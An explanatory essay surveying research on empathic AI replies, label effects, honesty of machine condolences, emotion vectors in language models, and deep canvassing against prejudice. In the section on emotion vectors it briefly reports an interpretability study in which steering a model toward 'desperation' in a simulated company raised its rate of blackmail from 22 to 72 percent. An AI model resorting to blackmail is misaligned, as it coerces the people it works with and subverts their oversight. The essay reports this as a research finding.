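### An average of many voices

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, offers an explanation for how models came to write this way, comparing their success to the wisdom of the crowd. In the classic case, from 1906, the statistician Francis Galton looked at several hundred guesses of an animal's weight at a livestock fair. The guesses varied widely, but their average was very close to the true weight and more accurate than most of the guesses.

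This works because independent errors cancel out. Suppose a typical guess is wrong by 80 pounds, some guesses are too high and others too low, and nobody copies anyone else. The typical error of the average is 80 divided by the square root of the number of guesses, so with 400 guesses it is 4 pounds. Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, so if the crowd tends to guess 50 pounds too high, the average will also be about 50 pounds too high.

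On Thornton's account, a language model learns from the writing of a vast number of people to predict what supportive language usually looks like, and there is nothing superhuman about this. People's faults in consoling others, such as being too blunt or changing the subject, differ from person to person, so they largely drop out of the prediction. Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that the process "wears off the sharp edges of individual human responses".

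The tactics people used most were also the ones models used most, with a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in one study (1 would be a perfect match). Model replies also vary less in quality. When GPT-4o scored Bergner and colleagues' replies for perspective-taking, the standard deviation was 0.4 for models, 1.4 for laypeople and 1.6 for professionals. If models lead mainly because they avoid bad replies, their lead should shrink against carefully chosen human replies, and it did when Wenger and colleagues switched to better ones.

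Self-disclosure doesn't fit the idea that model replies are a plain average of human writing. Models learn from forums like Reddit, where most of the popular comments in the second study included a story about the writer, so an average of those comments would often include personal stories. The models in the first study never told any. The stories most likely disappeared when developers trained the models further, rewarding some kinds of reply and discouraging others.

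The comparison also has a weak point, because averaging guesses gets closer to an animal's true weight, but a condolence has no correct wording. Averaging condolences gets closer to what most people would find suitable, which is also roughly what an outside rater scores. It also keeps the habits most people share, whether or not they are good. For instance, 89 percent of the graduates' replies and 89 to 99 percent of the models' included advice, which not everyone who has lost a father wants.

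### One reply or hundreds

Someone who reads a single reply can't tell that it follows a template, only whether it suits them. The template can still hurt if it doesn't fit that person's mood. In 20 of the *HEART* conversations, the person seeking support was angry or refused help. The models kept reassuring and solving problems, while people were more likely to name the tension or set a limit. Leading models that had outperformed the average person in ordinary conversations only matched that level in these, though 20 conversations is a small sample.

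Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the predictable rhythm of a chatbot's replies after several conversations. The rating experiments can't test this, because each rater read only four to eight replies, some written by people and some by models.

Studies of longer use mostly don't show people getting fed up with chatbots. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it, whichever version they used. The studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included three weeks of repeated conversations. When people could choose among styles of reply, most preferred the AI that kept affirming them, because it made them feel most understood. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared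 their feelings with an AI once were more likely to choose one over a person afterwards. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) suggests that predictability may be part of the appeal, since support from other people is less reliable.

There is some evidence the other way. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes earlier work in which repeated use of the chatbot Socrates 2.0 exposed repetitive questions and shallow conversation. It also describes a twelve-week study in which people talked about a narrowing range of things. The Socrates case suggests that adding more questions to the template wouldn't be enough, because questions can become formulaic too. None of these studies measured the template, and a study that asks people to return for each session can't easily show whether they would have come back on their own.

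The sameness would be most obvious to a bereaved person whose ten friends had all asked a chatbot to help with their condolences. Gueorguieva and colleagues worry that people could gradually get used to the template and start to expect it from one another. Someone who expected a paraphrase, a validation and a list of suggestions might then think that a friend who wrote "Ring me tonight" hadn't tried very hard.

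## The case that empathy loses value when a machine writes it

"Ring me tonight" comforts a bereaved person largely because somebody will pick up the phone. In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), the psychologist Anat Perry argues that empathic words in general depend on the person behind them and lose much of their worth when a machine writes them. First, someone who knows that a machine wrote a reply can no longer sense that anyone shares their pain or joy. Second, human empathy is tiring and limited, so a person who gives it to you shows that you matter to them, whereas a machine offers it to everyone without effort.

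Suppose a bereaved person receives "I'm so sorry about your dad" twice, once from a friend who typed it at midnight before an early shift, and once from a chatbot that produced it in a second, as it would have for anybody. On Perry's view, the friend's message is worth more.

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued in 2022 that AI can't, even in principle, replace human empathy in health care, because it has no lived experience. *Why care resists coding* (2026) argues that care also depends on mutual vulnerability and on someone being answerable for it. For example, a nurse who gives false comfort has to face the family the next day. The paper mainly objects to AI that takes over work with patients, and it accepts AI that helps clinicians who remain responsible for what they say.

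The Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett distinguishes "thin" empathy, roughly what a stranger could offer after reading one paragraph about you, from the "thick" empathy between people with a shared history and an ongoing relationship. The newsletter Cognitive Resonance interprets Crockett as saying that AI can mimic only the thin kind. Crockett has also called contests between people and models "rigged" because they ask people to write generic replies to strangers, which few would want when in distress.

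### Empathy as a forecast

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), a short paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, proposes that people use the empathy someone shows them to update their expectations of how close that person is to them and how committed that person will be in future. This works less well when empathy takes little effort or is automated or outsourced.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that an old colleague would stand by you in a crisis. After a death, 90 percent of colleagues who would stand by you send a thoughtful message, and so do 20 percent of those who wouldn't. If you receive one, the chance rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 percent. Now suppose a chatbot makes such messages so easy to write that 80 percent of those who wouldn't stand by you send one. The chance then rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53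 percent, so you learn almost nothing about your colleague from an equally thoughtful message.

This argument doesn't depend on whether machines have feelings. It also implies that readers should rate a person's message lower if a chatbot helped write it, which researchers can test.

### Changing only the label

Researchers can test whether the source matters by showing people the same text and varying only what they say about its author. The resulting change in ratings is the label effect. Rubin, Li, Perry and colleagues (2025) measured it in nine studies with 6,282 people in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Participants described emotional situations of their own, and a language model wrote every reply. Those who were told that a human had written their reply found it more empathic and supportive than those told that an AI had, and reported more positive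 and fewer negative emotions. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and models.

The researchers also prompted the model to stress one part of empathy at a time. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, participants rated replies that stressed understanding almost the same whether the replies were labeled as written by a person or by AI. They found replies that stressed shared feeling or care more empathic if they thought a person had written them. So a bereaved person might accept "You keep going back to the visit you cancelled" from a chatbot but be put off by "My heart is breaking for you."

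This pattern supports Perry's view, since you'd expect it if people believe a machine can work out what they feel but don't believe it can share the feeling or care. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) likewise note that people see AI as unable to feel, care or invest emotionally in a relationship.

Some participants who thought they had a human reply suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped to write it, and they rated it lower. The forecasting argument predicts this, but it is weak evidence, because readers may suspect a chatbot precisely because they dislike the reply. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes a better test, in which researchers labelled medical advice as coming from a human, an AI or a human with AI. Participants rated the advice as 0.27 SD more empathic with the human label than with the AI label (confidence interval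 0.12 to 0.42). With a difference of that size, a random rating of human-labelled advice is higher than a random rating of AI-labelled advice about 58% of the time. Advice with the mixed label was rated no more empathic than advice with the AI label.

In the same experiment, the human label also made the advice seem 0.28 SD more reliable, which suggests that part of the label effect is a general distrust of machines that has little to do with empathy. Wenger and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own results. But general distrust can't easily explain why Rubin and colleagues found almost no penalty for understanding.

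Labeling text as machine-written doesn't always lower its ratings. Festor and colleagues found no significant label effect in one experiment and only a small one in the next. But PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports that even graduate students in clinical psychology gave therapy text lower ratings once they learned that a machine had written it.

Labels may also matter less when a message is meant to persuade, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label. This result may not apply to condolences, which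 are partly about who sent them.

### Good words against a bad label

Raters who don't know who wrote a reply tend to prefer the models' replies, but labelling a reply as AI-written lowers its ratings. Comparing the two effects requires varying the real author and the stated author separately. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) did this in *AI can help people feel heard*. Participants described a complicated situation they were dealing with, then received a reply from a human or an AI, sometimes labelled with the wrong author.

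The design has four groups. Let H be how heard people feel after a human reply labeled as human, W the gain from the model's better words, and L the loss from labeling a reply as AI.

| | Label says a human wrote it | Label says an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A human wrote it | H | H − L |
| An AI wrote it | H + W | H + W − L |

Yin and colleagues found that W and L were both above zero, meaning that people felt more heard when the AI wrote the words but less heard when they believed it had. If every label is true, only the top left and bottom right cells remain, and the difference between them is W − L. Ovsyannikova and colleagues report that people in Yin's study who saw accurate labels felt about equally heard by humans and by the AI, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

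The model's writing advantage and the penalty for the AI label don't always cancel out. When Wenger and colleagues gave every reply its true label, the model's replies still scored 0.18 to 0.89 points higher than the human ones on a seven-point scale. The writing advantage shrinks when researchers find better human writers. The label penalty is larger for replies that express shared feeling, so a single figure for it can be misleading. The penalty may also change with time, as Wakslak cautioned in Labroots (2024).

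### What people choose

Outside a laboratory, people decide whom to ask before they see any reply. Wenger and colleagues examined that decision in four studies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a series of painful situations, and each time chose to draw a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In one situation, close to the bereavement message, you go to visit your father, having never told him how much you cared, and find that he has died in his sleep.

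| Study | Situations | Human chosen (%) | People who mostly chose a human (%) | People who mostly chose AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined, painful | 57.1 | 61 | 25 |
| 2 | Imagined, painful | 57.8 | 69 | 16 |
| 3 | Imagined, good and bad, with better human replies | 62.1 | 72 | 11 |
| 4 | Participants' own, good and bad | 58.4 | 48 | 26 |

The preference for humans was consistent but modest, and people still chose the machine about two times in five. In the fourth study, barely half of the participants chose a human most of the time. Wenger and colleagues suggest that the human replies in the third study were chosen more often because they were better.

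In every study, people preferred to hear from a human but rated the AI replies higher after reading them, which Wenger and colleagues call the AI empathy choice paradox. This can happen because people choose a source based on what they expect from it, but rate the words they read. They may also get something from a human reply that the main ratings didn't capture. The model did not reliably score higher than good human writers on how authentic the reply felt or how connected people felt to the writer.

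Rubin and colleagues offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a later human one, and many chose to wait. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that participants were willing to wait days or even weeks. Those who waited expected a person to understand them better, care more and make them feel less lonely, while those who picked the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

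Some people chose to wait so that a human would read what they had written, even though they would get no reply. This is the best evidence for Perry's side, because they had nothing to rate and could gain only the knowledge that somebody had read their story. However, waiting a week in a study is easier than waiting in the middle of the night after a funeral.

The evidence on effort supports Perry less, since Wenger and colleagues' participants saw more effort in the AI's replies than in the human ones. Perceived effort was more closely linked to empathy when the reply came from a person. In the second study, each extra point of effort was associated with one more point of empathy for human replies and 0.59 of a point for AI replies. But participants saw little effort in the typical human reply.

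Wenger and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have answered the effort question as if the AI were a person, or it may not have occurred to them that a reply takes a machine no effort. *Watching AI Think* (2026) suggests that a machine can easily give an impression of attention, and that people respond to it whether or not anyone made an effort. Participants who saw a chatbot display emotionally supportive "thinking" before it replied gave it an average empathy score of 55.6, against 45.8 for those who saw none.

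### The case for judging by the recipient

Defenders of empathic AI think the critics compare it with human empathy at its best. Inzlicht and Cameron, in their reply to Crockett, point out that thousands of people ask strangers on Reddit for help with their worries. Doctors, therapists and crisis counsellors aren't part of their clients' social lives either, so a strict demand for thick empathy would rule out much of the help that people now value. Even friends are sometimes tired and respond without much feeling.

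Inzlicht and Cameron also compare AI with the telephone, which critics once expected to ruin intimacy. A reader commented on their essay that a telephone carries one person's voice to another, while most uses of AI for loneliness aim to replace the other person. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't address people who have nobody to call.

Another reader objected that the rating studies measure a performance of empathy. A model might also beat people at writing a bitterly envious letter, and nobody would conclude that it was better at envy. The objection is right if the aim is to find out who empathizes well. *In praise of empathic AI* aims instead to find out how the words make people feel, and argues that people can benefit from empathy even when they believe it is simulated.

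Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, answer Perry more directly. They argue that a parent's empathy doesn't become worthless because the child doubts it, and that therapy can help someone who dislikes psychologists, so the recipient's attitude can't be what gives empathy its value. Attitudes can also change. In an earlier experiment, people led to believe that an AI had a caring motive found it more empathetic than others did.

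Tagesson and Stenseke also doubt the argument from scarcity. When people learned that empathy is unlimited, they became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group, and it is hard to imagine the person they hugged feeling cheated. Tagesson and Stenseke think an AI devoted to one person could even make that person feel uniquely important.

The parent example supports Perry's argument as much as it counters it, because the doubting child does have a parent who cares. The label experiments don't show whether doubts about a machine are mistaken. If the doubts are correct, changing people's attitudes would only spread a false belief. The argument about hugs is stronger because it suggests that people can value empathy without thinking it is scarce.

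Another reply is that critics set the bar too high. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and AI can plausibly do both. But AI doesn't necessarily meet even the functional definition in *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI*, because one function of empathy may be to show who will help later. Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds a bond they can rely on when one of them is in trouble.

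A chatbot may be very good at calming someone in the moment, but it is poorly suited to showing a widow which neighbours she can count on. People who define empathy by what it does for the recipient can accept both claims.

### Placebos and disclosure

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill, that can still make patients feel better because they expect it to. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Mark Thornton compares empathic AI to placebos and suggests that even clear benefits may not justify using it. The newsletter Mindful AI explains that placebos do relieve pain, but doctors should not lie to patients to achieve this, because deception does harm that the relief doesn't cancel.

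The comparison fits best when a user mistakes a chatbot for a person. The user's comfort then depends partly on a false belief, and the label effect is an estimate of how much comfort the user would lose on learning the truth. By this reasoning, a service must tell users that a machine is writing, even if they would feel better not knowing.

But some of the benefit remains after disclosure. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' fourth study knew when a reply came from an AI, and on average it still made them feel slightly more comforted and cared for than a stranger's reply did. Since this benefit doesn't depend on deception, the ban on lying gives no reason to withhold it.

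Companies have an incentive to make AI labels inconspicuous. The Harvard Business School AI Institute warns businesses that disclosing their use of AI may lower engagement and quality scores. Ajeesh and Joseph (2025), in *The compassion illusion*, want emotional AI to say clearly that it is artificial and to avoid implying that it has feelings. Mustafa Suleyman (2026), Microsoft's AI chief, calls in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits* for design norms and laws that keep people from mistaking AI agents for sentient beings.

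A label at the top of the screen identifying a chatbot as AI may not be enough, because users can know they are talking to a program and still be misled by a particular sentence. Ajeesh and Joseph write that users often take a chatbot's "I'm sorry you're feeling this way" as genuine concern.

### Which sentences are honest

The replies to the bereavement message can contain several kinds of claim, and a model can make some of them truthfully.

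| Sentence | What it claims | Honest from a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| "That's a hard thing to live with." | The situation is hard. | Yes |
| "I can see why you keep going back to it." | The writer has followed the person's reasoning. | Yes, if the rest of the reply bears it out |
| "I'm so sorry about your dad." | Either a customary condolence or a report of sorrow | Yes as a custom, if the reader knows a machine is writing; doubtful as a report |
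| "I'm here for you." | Either the service is available or the writer will stand by you. | Only about availability |
| "I know how you feel." | The writer has felt something similar. | No, on the usual view |
| "I lost my dad too." | The writer had a father, who died. | No |

"I'm sorry" is the hard case because people say it to strangers at funerals without feeling much, and nobody calls them liars, since everyone knows the custom. Insurance companies rely on the same custom in their letters, and a chatbot can too. But the longer and more intimate the conversation, the more likely the reader is to think the phrase expresses a real feeling. "I'm sorry for your loss" is safer for a chatbot to write than "I've been thinking about you all day."

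People sometimes say "I know how you feel" loosely, even to someone whose trouble they have never known, and it can annoy the listener. When a machine writes it, the phrase suggests a shared emotional experience. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* takes the strict view that such a reply "will be untruthful", however well it reads, because the machine does not share the experience.

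An invented memory of a father is false whatever one thinks about machine emotions, since a program has no father. The models that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied never told such stories, but models can make false claims about themselves. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 once claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

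If a person copies a chatbot's "I cried when I read your message" into a condolence card without having cried, the person is the one lying.

A model may lose less by being honest than one would expect. Rubin and colleagues found that labelling a reply as AI-written had almost no effect when the reply expressed understanding, which is what a model can most safely express. The penalty was larger for claims of feeling and care, which an honest model would have to limit. A model that says "You cancelled because you were tired, and now that one evening seems to outweigh everything else" loses little by not adding that its heart is breaking.

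### Whether anything lies behind the words

The table is based on the usual view that language models feel nothing. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic complicated that view in April 2026 by looking for traces of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and averaged them over each emotion's stories. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern specific to each one that they call an emotion vector. The vectors responded to meaning as well as wording. When the researchers changed only the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller from safe to dangerous, the activity along the vectors changed.

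The team then strengthened or weakened the vectors and found that this changed the model's behavior. In a simulated company, strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate at which the model resorted to blackmail from 22 to 72 percent, and doing the opposite cut it to zero. In another test, the researchers gave the model twelve emotional messages, including one from someone whose dog had died that morning. The "loving" vector was active just before the model answered each one, which the researchers connect with the model's tendency to reply empathetically.

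Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say the patterns don't imply subjective experience. They also found no emotional state that persisted in the model's activity, though the model can use earlier parts of a conversation and may track emotions that way. *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, also looks for the components that produce emotional expression, using input texts with no emotion words.

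In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), Goldenberg (one of Rubin's co-authors) and Gross think even the term "functional emotions" is too strong for language models. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They see nothing like that in Claude, and say its emotion vectors influence its output in the same way as any other feature of the context. They also point out that the same emotion looks different in the brain across people and occasions, so a vector that is the same every time seems to them more like a learned concept of fear than fear itself.

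They don't think emotion requires a body or conscious feeling, and they note that groups of people can have collective emotions without sharing a body. They would accept that a model had emotions if its emotion-like patterns caused lasting changes in how it processed information. Part of the disagreement is about whether looking back at earlier text could count as such a change.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that a model can represent a story character's or the user's fear without being afraid itself. If a "sad" vector activates when a model reads the bereavement message, the vector may simply represent the writer's sadness. The paper asks for evidence of patterns that track the system's own history and can't be fully explained by the emotion concepts in its training text.

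A chatbot can't settle whether it feels empathy by saying that it does. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, so a model would probably say it was sorry whether or not it felt anything. If the defenders of functional emotions are right, a model's "I'm sorry" expresses more than the same words in an insurance company's letter, but "I lost my dad too" would still be false.

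### Words or source

The two camps disagree about whether a reply's value depends on its words or on who the reader believes sent it. So far, both have affected ratings, and the relative size of the two effects depends on the human writers and on what the reply says. People's choices depend more on the source. Neither the ratings nor the choices show which matters more in the weeks after someone's father dies, because the experiments mostly used strangers as the human writers and asked for ratings soon after people read the replies.

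A decisive study would recruit people with a recent trouble and have each name a friend. Each participant would write about the trouble and get one reply, either written by the friend, a trained stranger, or a language model, or drafted by a model and sent by the friend. All replies would be of similar length. Half the participants would learn the true author before reading. The rest would learn only that the reply came from one of these sources, so the researchers would not have to lie to anyone. Friends would reveal themselves by mentioning shared memories, so the researchers would also ask readers to guess the author.

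Participants would rate the reply immediately. A month later they would report how lonely they felt and whom they had turned to since, and those who had not been told who wrote the reply would find out and rate it again. If the words matter most, people who knew their reply came from a model would do as well after a month as people who had a friend's reply, and learning the author late would change little. If the source matters most, people who had a friend's reply would be doing better after a month, even if they had rated it lower at first, and a model's draft sent by a friend would lose its value once the reader found out.

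## The case that empathy can change a hostile person's attitude

Unlike someone who writes about a dead father and hopes for a kind answer, the person who wrote the post about immigrants probably expects either agreement or a telling-off. A reply has to change that person's mind about people who aren't part of the conversation. It can try to make the writer feel for the immigrants, or it can show the writer some understanding. Campaigners often do both at once, but the two approaches involve different steps and can fail for different reasons.

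### Feeling for the target

A reply might change a hostile sender's attitude by getting them to think about what an immigrant family on their street feels. If the sender becomes concerned for that family, the concern may spread to immigrants in general, so that the sender thinks better of the group and has less wish to insult it. Wachs, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of the Prevention Program "HateLess. Together against Hatred"*, cite studies in which people with more empathy posted less online hate and were less accepting of it. These are correlations, though, and a decent upbringing could produce both the empathy and the restraint.

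In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of perspective-centred reply on Twitter. The table applies each kind to the post about immigrants.

| Kind | What the sender has to do | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional perspective taking | Imagine being the target | "Imagine you'd moved here last year and read that nobody can trust you around their things." |
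| Analogical perspective taking | Remember being attacked and compare | "Think of the last time someone online wrote you off without knowing you. Your neighbours from abroad feel like that when they read this." |
| Perspective getting | Take in what a target has actually been through | "A woman I work with came here eleven years ago. She read your post on her break and asked me if our whole street thinks that about her." |

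Traditional perspective taking relies on what the sender already believes. Someone who thinks immigrants come for the flats may imagine an immigrant delighted with their flat. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley) reports 25 experiments on whether telling people to take another's perspective improves their understanding of that person. It concludes that accurate understanding requires learning the other person's perspective from them, not imagining it. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* (Itzchakov and DeMarree, 2022), a review of research on attitude change, reports that perspective taking sometimes made people less accurate and more confident. An inaccurate guess can still be kind, so inaccuracy doesn't rule out a change of attitude, but it makes one less predictable.

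The analogical version avoids the problem because the sender knows their own memories first-hand. It could still go wrong if they decide that they got over what happened to them and other people should too. Perspective getting gives the sender new information, but they have to believe a stranger's story about a colleague they will never meet.

Imagining another person's situation can change some people's attitudes. In the survey experiment *Changing attitudes and provoking action*, white Americans who imagined themselves or someone close to them in prison became more supportive of releasing prisoners, and more of them wrote to their sheriff in support of it. Information alone had no such effect. However, these participants had agreed to take a survey, so the result may not apply to people reading replies to their own posts, who have not agreed to such an exercise.

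### Feeling understood

The other idea starts from the reasons people resist persuasion, several of which Kalla and Broockman (2019) describe in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. Changing their minds means admitting that they were wrong. Their current opinions may also support their self-respect, perhaps by tying them to a party or a group of friends. People also dislike seeing themselves as easily swayed, so an obvious attempt to persuade them can provoke reactance, or resistance to feeling pushed.

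Condemning people makes it harder for them to change their minds, because agreeing with the critic then means accepting the condemnation. When Hillary Clinton called many of Donald Trump's supporters a "basket of deplorables" in 2016, his campaign repeated the phrase in its advertisements. Wavering Trump voters who then switched to Clinton would have been accepting her description of themselves.

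High-quality listening is supposed to make it easier for a hostile person to change their attitude. *The effects of listening on speaker and listener* (2024) divides it into attention, comprehension and good intentions. Listeners show attention through things like eye contact and nodding, and comprehension by asking open questions and summarising what they heard. They show good intentions through a gentle tone, hedges such as "perhaps", and thanking someone for sharing something. A written reply can't include eye contact or nodding, but it can still include the questions, the summary and the thanks.

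An answer to the post about immigrants might be: "How long did you wait for an appointment? I'd be fed up as well. What did the surgery tell you?" It shows interest in the sender's trouble without agreeing or disagreeing about who caused it. If the theory is right, the sender feels safe from attack, becomes less defensive, and considers more than one side. They may then mention that the surgery is short of doctors, and will find that easier to accept because they said it themselves.

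Itzchakov and DeMarree review laboratory studies that fit this account. People who talked to a good listener were less defensive, saw both good and bad sides of an issue, and held less extreme views afterwards. In one series of studies, people who described their dislike of some group to a good listener came to dislike the group less. The review also cites a meta-analysis of motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor helps clients explore their mixed feelings. The method shifted adolescents' attitudes toward drug use by 0.44 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.2 to 0.67).

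But the same review describes a technique that changes minds by making people feel more threatened. In paradoxical thinking, the other person exaggerates your opinion until it looks irrational to you. For example, someone might ask the post's author, "Should the town refuse to let a foreign surgeon operate on you?" This seems to work best on people who already hold extreme views, provided the exaggeration doesn't go too far. A hostile person can therefore become more open-minded without feeling safe, though a sarcastic stranger is likely to misjudge how much to exaggerate.

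If a sender's attitude changes because they feel for the target, a vivid story should work even when a poor listener tells it, and showing the sender sympathy should achieve little on its own. If it changes because the sender feels understood, the same story should work much better coming from a good listener.

### Ten minutes on a doorstep

The best evidence comes from "deep canvassing", in which campaigners knock on doors, ask people what they think, and swap personal stories. Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied it in Miami, where the county had just passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination and campaigners feared a backlash.

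The canvassers first asked voters for their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each voter about a time when others had judged them negatively for being different, and encouraged them to use that experience to understand a transgender person's life. Finally, they asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind. Each conversation took about ten minutes.

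Broockman and Kalla recruited voters for what looked like an unrelated series of opinion surveys, then randomly assigned households to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. The 56 canvassers found 501 of these voters at home. Those who had the conversation about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer toward them than the recycling group did on a "feeling thermometer", which measures how warmly people feel about a group. The difference lasted at least three months and appeared both among people who began with below-average support and among those who began with more. For comparison, Americans' feelings toward gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

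Effects on support for the law took longer to appear, and the two groups didn't differ three days or three weeks after the visit. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the question. The other group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. The gap was about the same after everyone watched an attack advertisement.

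The result mattered partly because *Science* had recently retracted an article by LaCour and Green about canvassing by the same Los Angeles organisation. The new study showed that the method could work, but Broockman and Kalla said they could not be certain that perspective taking was the reason.

### Taking the stories out

Kalla and Broockman's later paper went further by removing part of the conversation. In the summer and autumn of 2018, local groups in Tennessee and California canvassed voters about unauthorized immigrants, just as President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants heading for the border. The researchers assigned people to one of three conversations:

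- In the full version, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion without judging it, swapped stories about immigrants they knew, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion when they really needed it. They also corrected misconceptions and made arguments.
- The shortened version kept the corrections and the arguments but dropped the non-judgmental exchange of stories.
- The comparison version was a minute of talk about something unrelated, such as housing or the news.

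Canvassers reached 2,374 people. The full version reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 SD on average, and the effect was still there about four and a half months later. The shortened version had an effect of 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 0.06 SD difference was statistically significant. These figures include people who opened the door and then refused to talk. Among those who began the conversation, the effect was 0.12 SD for the full version and 0.03 SD for the shortened one.

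An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is small. A randomly chosen person who got the full conversation would be more favourable to immigrants than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 52 times in 100. Those who got it strongly supported 33 percent of the inclusive policies on the survey, compared with 29 percent in the comparison group. The share they supported at all rose by only 2.2 percentage points, so much of the change may have been among people who were already sympathetic. The effects were also clear among Republicans and independents, but the voters had all answered a postal invitation to fill in surveys, and few of them are likely to have been as hostile as someone who insults immigrants online.

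The full conversations lasted 11 minutes on average and the shortened ones 5, so voters might have responded to the extra attention, but Kalla and Broockman's next experiment is evidence against this. Canvassers in four cities talked to people about transgender rights and showed them a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager tried to force her to use the men's toilet until other customers stepped in. In one version, canvassers and voters also exchanged their own stories. This version took almost three minutes longer than the one with only the video, but both had effects of 0.08 standard deviations.

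The effects of deep canvassing don't always last as well. In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), a different team used it to build support for reducing the number of people in jail. Support was higher a week later, but the gains were less durable after people saw an opposing message and after six months.

### The story or the listening

The 2018 experiment removed the stories and the non-judgmental way of exchanging them at the same time, so it can't show which one mattered. Later experiments separated them. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, found across three field studies that the effect was no weaker when canvassers dropped the questions about the voter's own experience and voters only heard about the lives of people in the other group. *Analogic perspective taking and attitudes toward political organizations*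 reports an online experiment on American teachers' unions in which people who only listened to a story changed about as much as those who also had to supply one. The experiment also raised support for some anti-union policies, so warmer feelings about a group don't always lead to political support for it.

*Listen for a change?* tested the effect of listening more rigorously. Trained canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorized immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers independently varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether they listened well and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the change was still there five weeks later. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and think harder about the subject, but the story worked just as well without it.

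Good listening therefore produced the early steps the theory describes, but not the final one. This contradicts a common belief among people who run such conversations. Roni Porat, one of the researchers, said in Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* that it "challenges a foundational assumption in how we approach dialogue across divides". The finding also weakens the explanation Kalla and Broockman originally gave for their results.

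The laboratory studies of listening could still be right, since they mostly tested whether people's own views soften as they talk, while the video experiment tested whether listening makes someone else's story more persuasive. On immigration, though, the video experiment deserves more weight because it was large, tested each ingredient separately and followed up after five weeks.

The experiment leaves two uses for kindness toward the sender. One is to avoid insulting them. Canvassers who didn't listen especially well still weren't insulting anybody, so the experiment doesn't show that condemnation is harmless. The other is to keep them in the conversation. The participants had already agreed to talk, but on a doorstep, listening may be what keeps people there long enough to hear the story. About 70 percent of the people that canvassers reached for the full conversation in 2018 stayed to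 the end. For the post about immigrants, this suggests that a sympathetic line about doctor's appointments may get the sender to read on, but the persuasion has to come from the line about a colleague who came here eleven years ago.

### Feeling for the victim and anger at the offender

In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith saw a problem with sympathy. When we watch one person injure another, he wrote, feeling for the sufferer serves only to "animate our fellow-feeling with his resentment against the offender". Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues quote this passage in *Artificial intelligence against hate* (2021) alongside Paul Bloom, who argues that empathy distorts moral judgement and that compassion serves better.

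The objection applies differently to bystanders and to the sender of the hateful post. Bystanders who feel the immigrant family's hurt may turn on the sender, and twenty furious replies could undo whatever a gentle one achieved. If the gentle reply works, the sender feels for someone they have just hurt. That may lead to remorse or to excuses, since people usually dislike seeing themselves as the offender.

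The post's author already feels sympathy for local people who can't get a flat or see a doctor, and this sympathy is part of why the author is angry with immigrants. More empathy for those local people would make the anger worse. A reply that opens with "it really is hard to get a flat here" is therefore risky, because it confirms the grievance before saying anything about the people blamed for it.

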